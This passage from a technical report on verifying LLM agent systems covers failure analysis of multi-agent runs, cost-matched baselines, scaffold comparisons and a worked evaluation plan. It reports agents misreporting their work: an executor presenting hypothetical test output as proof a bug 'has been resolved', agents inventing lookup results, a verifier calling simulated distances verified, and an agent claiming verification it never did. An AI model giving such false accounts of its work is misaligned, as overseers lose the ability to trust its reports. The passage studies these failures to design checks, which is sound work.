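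In December 2025, Feng, Trinh and colleagues ran an AI agent on 700 mathematical problems posed by Paul Erdős that a public database listed as open (*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, 2026). The agent's own verifier, a language model, passed 212 answers. Mathematicians could not clearly grade 12 of them. Of the other 200, 137 were fundamentally flawed and 63 were technically correct, but only 13 of the 63 addressed the problem Erdős had meant.

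A precision of 6.5% meets the cost rule only if the harm from a wrong answer is less than 7% of the benefit of a right one. That was plausible here, because experts examined every candidate before publication, so a false acceptance only took up some of their time. If the system had published its accepted answers directly, it should have returned no answers.

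## Finding out why a system with checks still fails

Precision and abstention rates show how often a system fails, but not why. To find out, a builder has to read the logs of failed runs. A run is one complete attempt at a task, and its log records every message, tool call and result. Earlier sections covered some causes of failure, such as incomplete rules, mistranslated statements and stalled repair loops. In many other failures, the log already contained the information needed to catch the error, but the system didn't use it.

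### How to read a failed run

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, analysed 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, in which several agents with different roles exchange messages. A simplified version of their method has five steps:

1. Confirm that an agent produced the final answer.
2. Work back from the failure to the earliest step that contains the false belief behind it.
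3. List the later steps that relied on that belief.
4. Look for anything that contradicted the belief before the failure, and note whether an agent mentioned it or acted on it.
5. Decide which check could have read that evidence and corrected the belief.

Many of the runs come from Magentic-One, a system in which an orchestrator directs agents that browse the web, read files and write code. A text search of 58 published failures of this system found 26 that ended when the model provider's content filter blocked the orchestrator. In 25 of them, the scaffold then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. For 21 of those 25 failures, the published label lists an agent other than the orchestrator as responsible.

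The second step matters because the most visible mistake often results from an earlier one. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, describe an agent that had to identify a snooker match from details about the players, their scores and the referee. The clearest contradiction came late in the run, when the agent used the year the winner turned professional to satisfy a condition about the loser. But it had favoured the wrong match from the start, before checking most of the conditions, so correcting the year would not have led it to the right one.

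### A test that nobody ran

Wang, Wen and colleagues examined in detail one run in which a system called HyperAgent worked on a bug in Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. The bug was that using a certain slider blocked input to the other controls in the window. HyperAgent has a planner that delegates work to a navigator, an editor and an executor.

After the code changed, the executor wrote and ran a test script. The script opened an interactive window, and its only output was a message about fonts. The executor noted that someone would have to operate the plot by hand, but its report listed the interactions, gave hypothetical output and concluded that the problem "has been resolved". The report ended with "The above output is just an example". The planner thanked the executor for the results, declared the solution tested and ended the run.

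The false belief that the fix had passed a test came from the executor's report. The planner then repeated the claim without the caveat. The real output, which had nothing to do with sliders, contradicted the claim, as did the report's last line.

The scaffold could have caught this by requiring a record of the test before accepting the claim. For a graphical program, the record should include a log of interactions or automatic tests of the controls. The scaffold could also have refused to end the run until every required test was complete. A second model that read only the planner's summary would probably have approved the work, because the summary no longer contained the caveat. The fix may be correct, but a score based on the finished code would not show that the system never completed its own test.

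### What the 95 runs had in common

The errors occurred early, at a median of 18% of the way through the run. In 42% of runs, the first error was a wrong decision by an agent that had enough information. In 26%, an agent made something up, such as the result of a lookup it never performed.

In 68 runs (72%), the log contained evidence contradicting the error before the failure. Agents acted on this evidence in only seven runs. In 60 of the 68 (88%), an agent either had the evidence in its input but never mentioned it (41 runs) or acknowledged it and carried on (19 runs). In one of these 60 runs, a verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

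For each run, the study listed every control that could have both observed the error and reached the false information, then chose the most direct one. The table shows some of these controls.

| Control | Could have reached the error | Most direct control |
|---|---|---|
| Independent judge that reads the unused evidence | 74% | 12% |
| Task terms (goal, limits and permissions) fixed at the start | 67% | 18% |
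| Re-checking beliefs against the environment before acting | 43% | 18% |
| Rule for stopping stalled runs | 40% | 15% |
| Recording a source for every stored fact | 38% | 21% |
| Tests | 21% | 8% |
| Local checkpoint | 1% | 0% |

An independent judge covers the most runs because it can read whatever the agents ignored. Recording sources was the most direct control more often than any other, since a rule against storing facts without a source would have immediately rejected many made-up facts.

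A checkpoint saves the agent's state so the scaffold can restore it later. Restoring the state from just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs, but checkpoints get credit for only one in the table. This is probably because a checkpoint doesn't detect errors, so another check must first determine when to restore and how far back to go. In 56 runs, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, and the restored agent would have repeated it.

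These percentages are judgements made without rerunning the systems with the controls in place. An AI model, Claude, annotated the runs, and the study reports no human agreement check. In the 88 runs that already had human labels, Claude's starting point was within one step of the human-marked decisive step 59% of the time. The labels for kinds of error are probably less certain than the findings that contradicting evidence existed. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that AI judges often agree on whether a run failed but disagree about the type of failure.

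A judge in a live system would also have a harder job than the annotator, who knew that every run had failed. Wang, Feng and colleagues gave four models 1,000 logs, each containing at least one error and divided into about 12 segments on average. The models identified the first faulty segment in 10% to 16% of cases when they read a log in one pass. This rose to 20% to 24% with DRIFT, a procedure that lists the agent's claims, looks for evidence for each one and traces which later segments rely on it. A judge can reject an answer without finding the first error, so its success rate as a verifier could be higher. But the study of 95 runs included no successful ones, so it can't show how often a judge would reject good work.

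### Errors that agents noticed but did not repair

In 29 of the 95 runs (31%), an agent, tool or verifier flagged a problem. Agents responded to problems in 34 runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan. Four responses removed part of the false information, and none removed all of it. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but kept the false information that had caused the problem, so the system soon got stuck in a similar loop.

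In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) use the term "detection without consequence" for cases where an agent detects a problem but the detection doesn't change the outcome. They studied more than 2,500 runs in which agents represented different people or organisations, using recent models such as Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. One shopping agent noticed that a merchant's claim of an 18-day wait conflicted with a warehouse list showing units in stock, but it still abandoned the purchase. In a software release, a security agent marked a malicious package "BLOCK", but nothing in the system enforced the warning, and the agent responsible for the release shipped the package anyway.

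*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports no case in which an agent fetched a document again or repeated a query to test another agent's factual claim. Verification happened only where the system enforced it, for example by automatically comparing outputs. The tagging was partly automated, so some exceptions may have gone unnoticed. The paper also lists ignored corrections and failed attempts to recover among the causes of failure.

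In *MASIF*, Huang, Narechania and Sinha (2026) tested how correcting a faulty step affects a run. They restored each run to the point just before a local error, replaced the faulty step with a correction by Gemini 3.1 Pro and let the system continue. For comparison, they continued from the same point with the original step. For five of the seven set-ups, the table shows how often runs that had originally failed then succeeded.

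| System and task | Original step | Corrected step |
|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT, multiple-choice knowledge questions | 1.0% | 47.2% |
| AG2, olympiad problems | 28.0% | 51.0% |
| AG2, grade-school mathematics | 42.1% | 49.4% |
| Magentic-One, questions requiring tools | 2.7% | 7.6% |
| MrlX, web research | 9.5% | 5.8% |

Correcting the step rescued 23 to 46 percentage points more failed runs in four of the seven set-ups, while the differences in the other three could be due to chance. The largest gains were on multiple-choice questions, where a correction from a strong model may largely give away the answer. Correcting one step made little difference on longer research tasks, possibly because such runs contain several errors. In about a third of Wang, Wen and colleagues' runs, a second, independent fault contributed to the failure.

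Comparison runs matter too. On grade-school mathematics, simply continuing from the same point fixed 42% of failures. A builder who reran those failures only with a new check would wrongly credit the check with most of that recovery.

To repair an error fully, the scaffold also has to revise whatever depended on it. In the Lisbon example, that means correcting the hotel bill, recalculating the total and then reconsidering the boat tour. A list of claims and their later uses, like the one in DRIFT, would show what needs revising.

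### Five causes behind "incorrect verification"

Builders often classify failures with MAST, a taxonomy that Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* MAST has 14 failure modes in three groups: problems with specification or system design, misalignment between agents, and faulty verification of the task. "Incorrect verification" means an agent checked a wrong output and approved it. A separate mode covers runs where the check was missing or incomplete.

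The label is more common in failed runs, but it also occurs in successful ones. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) found it in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful runs with Gemini 3 Flash. With GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 94% and 50%. The label also doesn't show what the verifier should have examined. Wang, Wen and colleagues assigned it to 44 of their 95 runs and found that it covered five kinds of error. The table illustrates each with an invented Lisbon example.

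| Original error | Runs | Lisbon example | What the verifier should examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decision | 16 | The agent plans a museum visit for Monday despite having the opening hours | The opening hours |
| Invented fact | 16 | The agent reports a room price it never looked up | The source of the price |
| Corrupted handoff | 6 | The planner asks another agent for two nights instead of three | The user's original request |
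| Misread observation | 4 | The agent reads a price per person as the price for two | The booking page |
| Defective brief | 2 | The task description contains the wrong travel dates | The dates, confirmed with the user |

Adding a second verifier that reads the same material may catch few additional errors, because the two can miss the same ones, just as repeated samples from one model share mistakes. If each verifier misses 20% of errors and the second misses 80% of the ones the first missed, 16% get past both, compared with 4% if their misses were independent.

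### Right answers from faulty runs

Reading only failed runs also misses errors that did no harm. Wang, Feng and colleagues collected 2,790 runs of deep-research agents, which answer questions by running long series of searches. The agents used GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Human experts reviewed errors proposed by AI models and found at least one error in 97.3% of failed runs and 36.9% of successful ones. The experts could see the correct answer, which may have led them to look harder for errors in failed runs.

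In one successful run, the agent had to identify a history essay whose author had later given seven talks on the Siege of Leningrad. A helper agent reported a historian with seven such talks, but the log contained no searches that supported this. The main agent repeated the claim and said it had independently verified all the conditions. The essay title was correct, so an answer check would have passed the run, but the stated evidence would have misled a reader who relied on it.

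Rejecting every run with a faulty step would be too strict, because the study's figures imply that about 27% of the runs with an error still ended with the right answer. The error rates also suggest that process checks would be most useful where agents make decisions or write the final answer. Experts marked errors in 60.5% of decision segments and 51.8% of final-answer segments, but in only 2.9% of the segments where agents searched for information.

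Huang, Narechania and Sinha found local errors in 54.3% of successful runs, using a broader definition of error that includes failed tool calls and unnecessary actions. In those runs, the system carried forward 51 of the 225 errors without repairing them. A builder who also reads successful runs may find such errors before they cause a failure.

### When a model misjudges a tool's verdict

Even a reliable verifier may not help if a model misjudges the verifier's verdict. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) asked models to decide whether C and C++ functions had security vulnerabilities. They gave the models notes from a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it. Some notes were false assurances that a missing safety check was present, and others were false alarms that an existing check was missing.

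The model deepseek-chat found 64% of the vulnerable functions when given false assurances, compared with 75% when given true notes about the same operations. In a later replication, four of seven models lost 13 to 19 percentage points. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the 11 model configurations, and they raised deepseek-chat's accuracy on repaired functions from 67% to 79%.

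The reason may be that the model disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. After an alarm, it usually looked for the supposedly missing check and found it, whereas nothing in an assurance prompted it to look. When the researchers asked it to verify each claim separately, it rejected 76% of the claims in the false assurances, so it could often recognise them. But it also rejected 45% of the true warnings. Builders therefore have to guard against the model accepting a wrong "pass" as well as rejecting a correct "fail".

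Prompt instructions did not reliably solve the problem. In the first test, presenting assurances as claims to verify raised the share of vulnerable functions found from 64% to 82%. In a replication on other functions, the share rose only from 38% to 45%, which could have been due to chance.

A separate call that checked each claim worked better. The scaffold then showed the model which claims the code contradicted. When the notes gave false assurances, this raised deepseek-chat's detection rate on new functions from 54% to 66%, with no loss when the notes were true. The rate for qwen-plus rose from 78% to 84%, which could be due to chance. The method doubles the number of calls.

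### From symptom to check

The table lists signs to look for in a log, with the most likely cause of each. The builder should confirm the cause by tracing the error back through the log before adding the check.

| Symptom | Probable cause | Check to add |
|---|---|---|
| No agent wrote the final answer | The scaffold filled in an answer after a crash | Return no answer and record the crash |
| Agents solve a different problem from the user's | A handoff changed the task | Save the original request and compare each handoff with it |
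| A fact has no matching tool result | An agent invented it | Refuse to store facts without a source |
| An agent reports a test, but the log contains no result | The test never ran or never finished | Require a test record before the run can end |
| A belief conflicts with a page or database | An agent misread the source, or the information is out of date | Read the source again before acting |
| An agent notes a contradiction and continues | The warning can't block anything | Hold the action until a test or a person resolves the contradiction |
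| New plans lead back to the same loop | The false belief is still in the plan | Remove the belief and everything based on it, and limit repeated attempts |
| A model accepts a false "pass" | It trusts assurances without checking them | Verify the assurance in a separate call and show the result |
| A model dismisses a correct warning | It gives the warning too little weight | Require a test or a person to clear the warning |
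| Every check passes, but the result is wrong | A rule is missing or mistranslated | Compare the rules with the original request and add or correct them |

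## Testing whether the checks are worth their cost

A log can show that a check caught an error, but the generator might have fixed more errors if it had used the same tokens to try again. To find out, a builder has to compare the checked system with simpler methods that cost the same.

### What a fair test holds equal

A fair test runs the same model on the same questions with and without the checks. The runs without checks include both a single call and a majority vote among as many calls as the checked system's budget allows. Something other than the verifier, such as an answer key or a hidden test set, determines which answers are right. The results list accuracy, abstentions, cost and delay separately. Leaving out any of these parts can make the checks look better than they are.

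| What the test leaves out | How this flatters the checks |
|---|---|
| The same model on both sides | The scaffold gets credit for a better generator |
| The cost of checking | The checked system uses several times as much compute as its rival |
| A majority vote | The checks get credit for gains that come from repeated attempts |
| An independent measure of truth | Wrong answers that fool the verifier count as successes |
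| Abstentions | The system looks accurate because it answers only easy questions |
| Delay | Repair rounds must run one after another, while votes can run at the same time |

Bahuguna shows how much the choice of baseline matters. One rule in the study used the agreement among eight samples to decide whether to draw more. It seemed to improve accuracy over a single sample, but compared with a plain vote among 64 samples, it captured 0.8% of the possible improvement for one model and −1.6%, a slight loss, for the other. The rule did save computation, using an average of 40 to 46 samples per question instead of 64.

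Another useful baseline is a model call with a higher token limit and no checks. In *Think Again or Think Longer?* (2026), raising the model's initial limit from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens matched selective verification on grade-school mathematics and used fewer tokens overall.

### Checks and votes at equal compute

Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared majority voting with a verifier that writes a critique of each solution before its verdict. The same model, or a fine-tuned copy, did both jobs. If a critique is λ times as long as a solution, then drawing *S* solutions and checking each one *V* times costs

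cost = *S*(1 + λ*V*),

in units of one solution. Voting costs only *S*. With Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers allowed critiques twice as long as solutions, so a solution with 32 critiques cost as much as 65 unchecked ones.

When Singhi and colleagues included the compute used for critiques, the verifier needed 8 times as much compute as voting to reach the same accuracy. Earlier comparisons had given the verifier and voting the same number of solutions, which made the verifier look efficient because it matched voting's accuracy with a quarter as many. The table shows the results for four models on competition mathematics.

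| Generator and test | Compute needed to match voting | Gain over voting's best result | Compute needed for that gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | 8× | 3.8% | 128× |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH | 64× | 5.4% | 512× |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MATH | 4× | 1.7% | 64× |
| QwQ-32B (a reasoning model), AIME 2025 | 4× | 2.5% | 16× |

For Llama-3.1-8B, voting stopped improving at around 128 solutions. A vote can't select a right answer that the model seldom reaches, but a good verifier can. The verifier's relative gain was therefore larger on hard problems, at up to 30%. Some of the smaller gains may be due to chance. The 2.5% gain on graduate-level science, for example, amounts to fewer than two of the test's 64 questions.

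For builders who have enough compute for both solutions and critiques, the best number of solutions grew as compute^0.57 and the best number of critiques per solution grew as compute^0.39. With ten times the compute, a builder would generate about 3.7 times as many solutions and about 2.5 times as many critiques of each one.

Most later studies also find that voting works better when the budget is small. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) reports that two self-correction methods, Self-Refine and Reflexion, performed worse than repeated sampling with the same number of tokens in models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters.

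*When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) compares a verifier with a vote, both of which can abstain. The verifier used 44,761 output tokens per problem, enough for eight plain attempts, so the vote used eight attempts and returned an answer only if they all agreed. The verifier accepted 105 answers over three runs, and 92 (88%) were right. The vote returned 35 answers, and 29 (83%) were right. The verifier therefore gave about two more right answers per run. The 95% confidence interval for the vote is 67% to 92%, which includes the verifier's 88%, so the test can't show which method is more precise.

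How the budget counts input tokens also matters, because the verifier reads far more text than it writes. The same budget covers 19 plain attempts instead of eight if input tokens count as much as output tokens, and about 11 if they count a fifth as much.

Checks can also do better than voting on the same token budget. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) tests a method that judges mathematical solutions by splitting them into parts, proposing possible errors and validating each one. At every token budget shown, this method rejected at least as many faulty solutions as a vote among verdicts on the whole solution. However, each result is the best one found within the budget, and the new method had more chances of a lucky result because it had two settings to vary, while voting had one.

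Bhat and colleagues' coding test shows a clearer advantage for checks. With Qwen3-30B, a plain run solved 56.1% of the VERINA-CODE problems. Having the model choose the best of four attempts raised this only to 56.6%, with four times the tokens. Compiler checks during reasoning raised it to 71.6%, with 1.34 times the tokens. The compiler supplied information that extra attempts and the model's own judgment did not. But the study didn't compare against majority voting, even on its multiple-choice tests, where voting would have been easy.

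Voting can be expensive when the answers are long, because a model has to read the agent runs to find out whether they agree. When the answers are numbers, a program can count the matches at almost no cost. The selection method proposed in *VeriHarness* (2026) cost $3.92 per task with Claude Opus 4.8, about half the estimated cost of a majority vote among ten runs.

### Tests in which checks gained nothing

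Yin's mathematics system split each problem into parts, solved them, checked the results with a computer algebra program and combined them. It solved 16, 15 and 13 of 20 problems in three runs, while the model alone solved all 20 every time. Yin attributes the lower scores mainly to how the model split the problems. The checker had passed all 42 of its unit tests, but the model sometimes gave it the wrong subproblem.

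In Yin's coding study, the plain model passed the tests for all 164 HumanEval problems and six harder ones, so type information and a type checker had nothing to improve. With no failures in 164 problems, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 1.8%, so a check could hardly raise the pass rate by more than that. But wrong programs passed the same HumanEval tests in Stroebl's study, so some of the 164 programs may be faulty.

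Yin suggests that the mathematics checks are useful for reporting errors rather than improving accuracy. The evidence is a few examples, such as a wrong discriminant that the checker caught and the model then corrected. To test the idea, a builder would have to measure how many wrong answers and how many right answers the system flags.

### Whether gains survive stronger models

A strong model makes fewer errors, so the same check has less to gain in percentage points. A fairer comparison across models also gives the share of errors that the checks remove:

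share removed = (score with checks − score without) / (100% − score without).

The table shows the results of this formula for Bhat and colleagues' full set of checks. In the telecom test's dual mode, the agent must work with a simulated customer who also has tools.

| Test and model | Without checks | With checks | Gain in points | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VitaBench, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.0% | 23.0% | 6.0 | 7% |
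| VitaBench, GPT-5.4 mini | 23.5% | 27.8% | 4.3 | 6% |
| VitaBench, GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 57.7% | 2.7 | 6% |
| Telecom solo, Qwen3-30B | 32.2% | 87.7% | 55.5 | 82% |
| Telecom solo, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.1% | 84.3% | 37.2 | 70% |
| Telecom solo, GPT-5.4 mini | 71.5% | 94.7% | 23.2 | 81% |
| Telecom dual, Qwen3-30B | 24.6% | 55.3% | 30.7 | 41% |
| Telecom dual, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.3% | 59.2% | 21.9 | 35% |
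| Telecom dual, GPT-5.4 mini | 44.5% | 59.4% | 14.9 | 27% |

In all three settings, the gain in points shrinks as the starting score rises. The share of errors removed stays about the same on VitaBench, shows no clear trend in solo mode, and falls in dual mode. This share varies much more between settings than between models, so a builder can't use the telecom result to predict the gain on another task. Three models per setting are too few to establish a trend, especially without confidence intervals. The largest model, GPT-5.4, appears only on VitaBench, and its 2.7-point gain could be due to chance.

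Builders can also pay for a better model. On VitaBench, switching from GPT-5.4 mini to GPT-5.4 adds 31.5 points, compared with 4.3 from adding checks to the smaller model. In the telecom test's solo mode, Haiku with checks beats GPT-5.4 mini without them. The study gives no token counts for these commercial models, so it doesn't show which option costs less.

The telecom comparison also lacks a baseline in which the model is given the same rules that the checks enforce. Some of those rules were missing from the written policy, and none of the study's ablations puts the corrected policy in the model's prompt without any checks. Such a run would show how much of the gain comes from knowing the rules and how much from enforcing them.

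### Elaborate and minimal scaffolds

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared simple scaffolds with commercial coding products. It measured each agent's time horizon, which is how long humans take on tasks that the agent completes 50% of the time. With Opus 4.5, Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code was no better than ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts, reads the result and acts again. Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7% of samples when METR resampled its data. With GPT-5, OpenAI's Codex beat METR's own Triframe scaffold in 14.5% of samples. Neither difference was significant.

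To check for distortions in the comparison, METR looked for cheating, rescored correct answers that had failed because of stray spaces or line breaks, and quadrupled Claude Code's token budget, which barely changed the result. However, Triframe is not minimal, because it has models propose and rate several actions at each step. The commercial tools also mainly serve people who check in on the work, while METR's agents worked alone.

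*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) found much larger differences. The study tested five models with three scaffolds: ReAct; a planner, an actor and a rater that reviews progress; and a planner followed by an executor. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the rater scaffold. GPT-5.5's scores differed by only 6 points across the three scaffolds.

The 28-point gap for Opus excludes runs that failed because of a software fault. With those runs counted as wrong, the gap is 14 points. The fault affected only some scaffolds, and the excluded runs may not have been typical, so the true effect is uncertain. ReAct also had different tools from the other two scaffolds. All the models ran with reasoning mode off, and a planning stage might help less if the model could already reason at length.

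The results don't show that the rater caused the improvement. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 75.2% on the harder questions with the rater scaffold but 86.0% with the planner and executor, which had no rater. The planner and executor also cost less, at $0.23 per right answer compared with $0.41 for the rater scaffold.

Other comparisons give conflicting evidence on whether scaffolds matter less for better models. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that SWE-bench scores ranged from 33.6% to 53.6% across scaffolds with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only from 73.2% to 77.6% with Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. The second range covers fewer scaffolds, though, which tends to make it narrower. In *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), the choice of scaffold changed MiniMax-M2.7's score by only two points but mattered much more for the stronger Claude Opus 4.7, which did best with a minimal scaffold.

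### Do better models make checks unnecessary?

One view is that models need less of the scaffold as they improve. In March 2026, Anthropic described a system in which one agent builds an application and another evaluates it. A summary, Understanding Data's *Generator-Evaluator Harness Design*, reports that the developer removed parts of the scaffold as the models improved. For instance, Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish early as its context filled up, so the scaffold cleared the context and restarted. Opus 4.5 mostly didn't finish early and could work in one continuous session. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) adds that a stronger model leaves less room for improvement and that a scaffold can turn the model's correct answers into wrong ones.

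The opposing view is that outside checks remain useful because their errors are independent of the model's. A more capable agent still can't know a hotel's current price without looking it up. Even a weaker checker can help. Kwok and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash choose among GPT-5.5's attempts, which removed about 20% of the errors, but they compared this with a single attempt and not with an equally expensive alternative.

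The two views mostly concern different parts of a system. Smaller steps, planning prompts and self-review make up for weaknesses that a better model may not have, so builders should retest them with every new model. A database lookup, a compiler or a company policy rule supplies information that even a very capable model may lack, so these outside checks will probably stay useful for longer. An outside check can still stop being worth its cost if the errors it catches become rare.

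The cost of a check also includes the work it triggers. In the Opus 4.6 run that Understanding Data describes, the first round of evaluation cost $3.24 of the $124.70 total, but the next two rounds of building cost $42.77.

### A worked evaluation plan

Suppose a company's system answers customers' questions about the cost of a trip. One plain call costs $0.10 and the checked system costs $0.30, so the equal-budget baseline is a vote among three plain calls. The company wants to detect a 5-point improvement over the vote.

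Both methods should answer the same questions, because only the questions on which they differ affect the comparison. Let *b* be the share that only the checked system gets right, *e* the share that only the vote gets right, and *d* = *b* − *e*. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of questions needed is about

*n* = 7.85 × (*b* + *e* − *d*²) / *d*².

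If a pilot suggests that *b* is 10% and *e* is 5%, the company needs about 463 questions. If each method answered a different set of questions, it would need about 1,250 for each. The test could then run as follows:

1. Collect 500 new questions that nobody used to write the rules or tune the checks.
2. Have people work out the right answers without seeing the verifier's verdicts.
3. Fix the prompts, budgets and rules for abstaining before the test. The vote returns nothing if all three answers differ.
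4. Run all three systems and record each answer, its cost and the time it took.

The results might look like this:

| System | Right | Wrong | No answer | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One plain call | 340 | 160 | 0 | $50 |
| Vote among three | 350 | 100 | 50 | $150 |
| Checked system | 375 | 75 | 50 | $150 |

Suppose only the checked system was right on 50 questions and only the vote was right on 25. The difference is 5 points, and its 95% confidence interval is

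*d* ± 1.96 × √((*b* + *e* − *d*²) / *n*),

or 1.6 to 8.4 points. The checks probably help, but the gain could be too small to matter. Compared with one plain call, the checked system costs $2.86 for each additional right answer and the vote costs $10. The company should also add the cost of writing and maintaining the rules, and compare typical and slowest response times.

The interval assumes that the 500 questions are independent. If the company made them by writing five versions of each of 100 trips, a method may tend to get all five versions right or all five wrong. With a correlation of 0.5 within each group, the 500 questions provide as much information as 167 independent ones, and the interval widens to −0.8 to 10.8 points. The same problem arises when a system answers each question several times. Starace handled this by resampling whole questions, with all their attempts, and using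 the same questions for every scaffold. The company could also resample whole trips, but it would need more trips to narrow the interval much.
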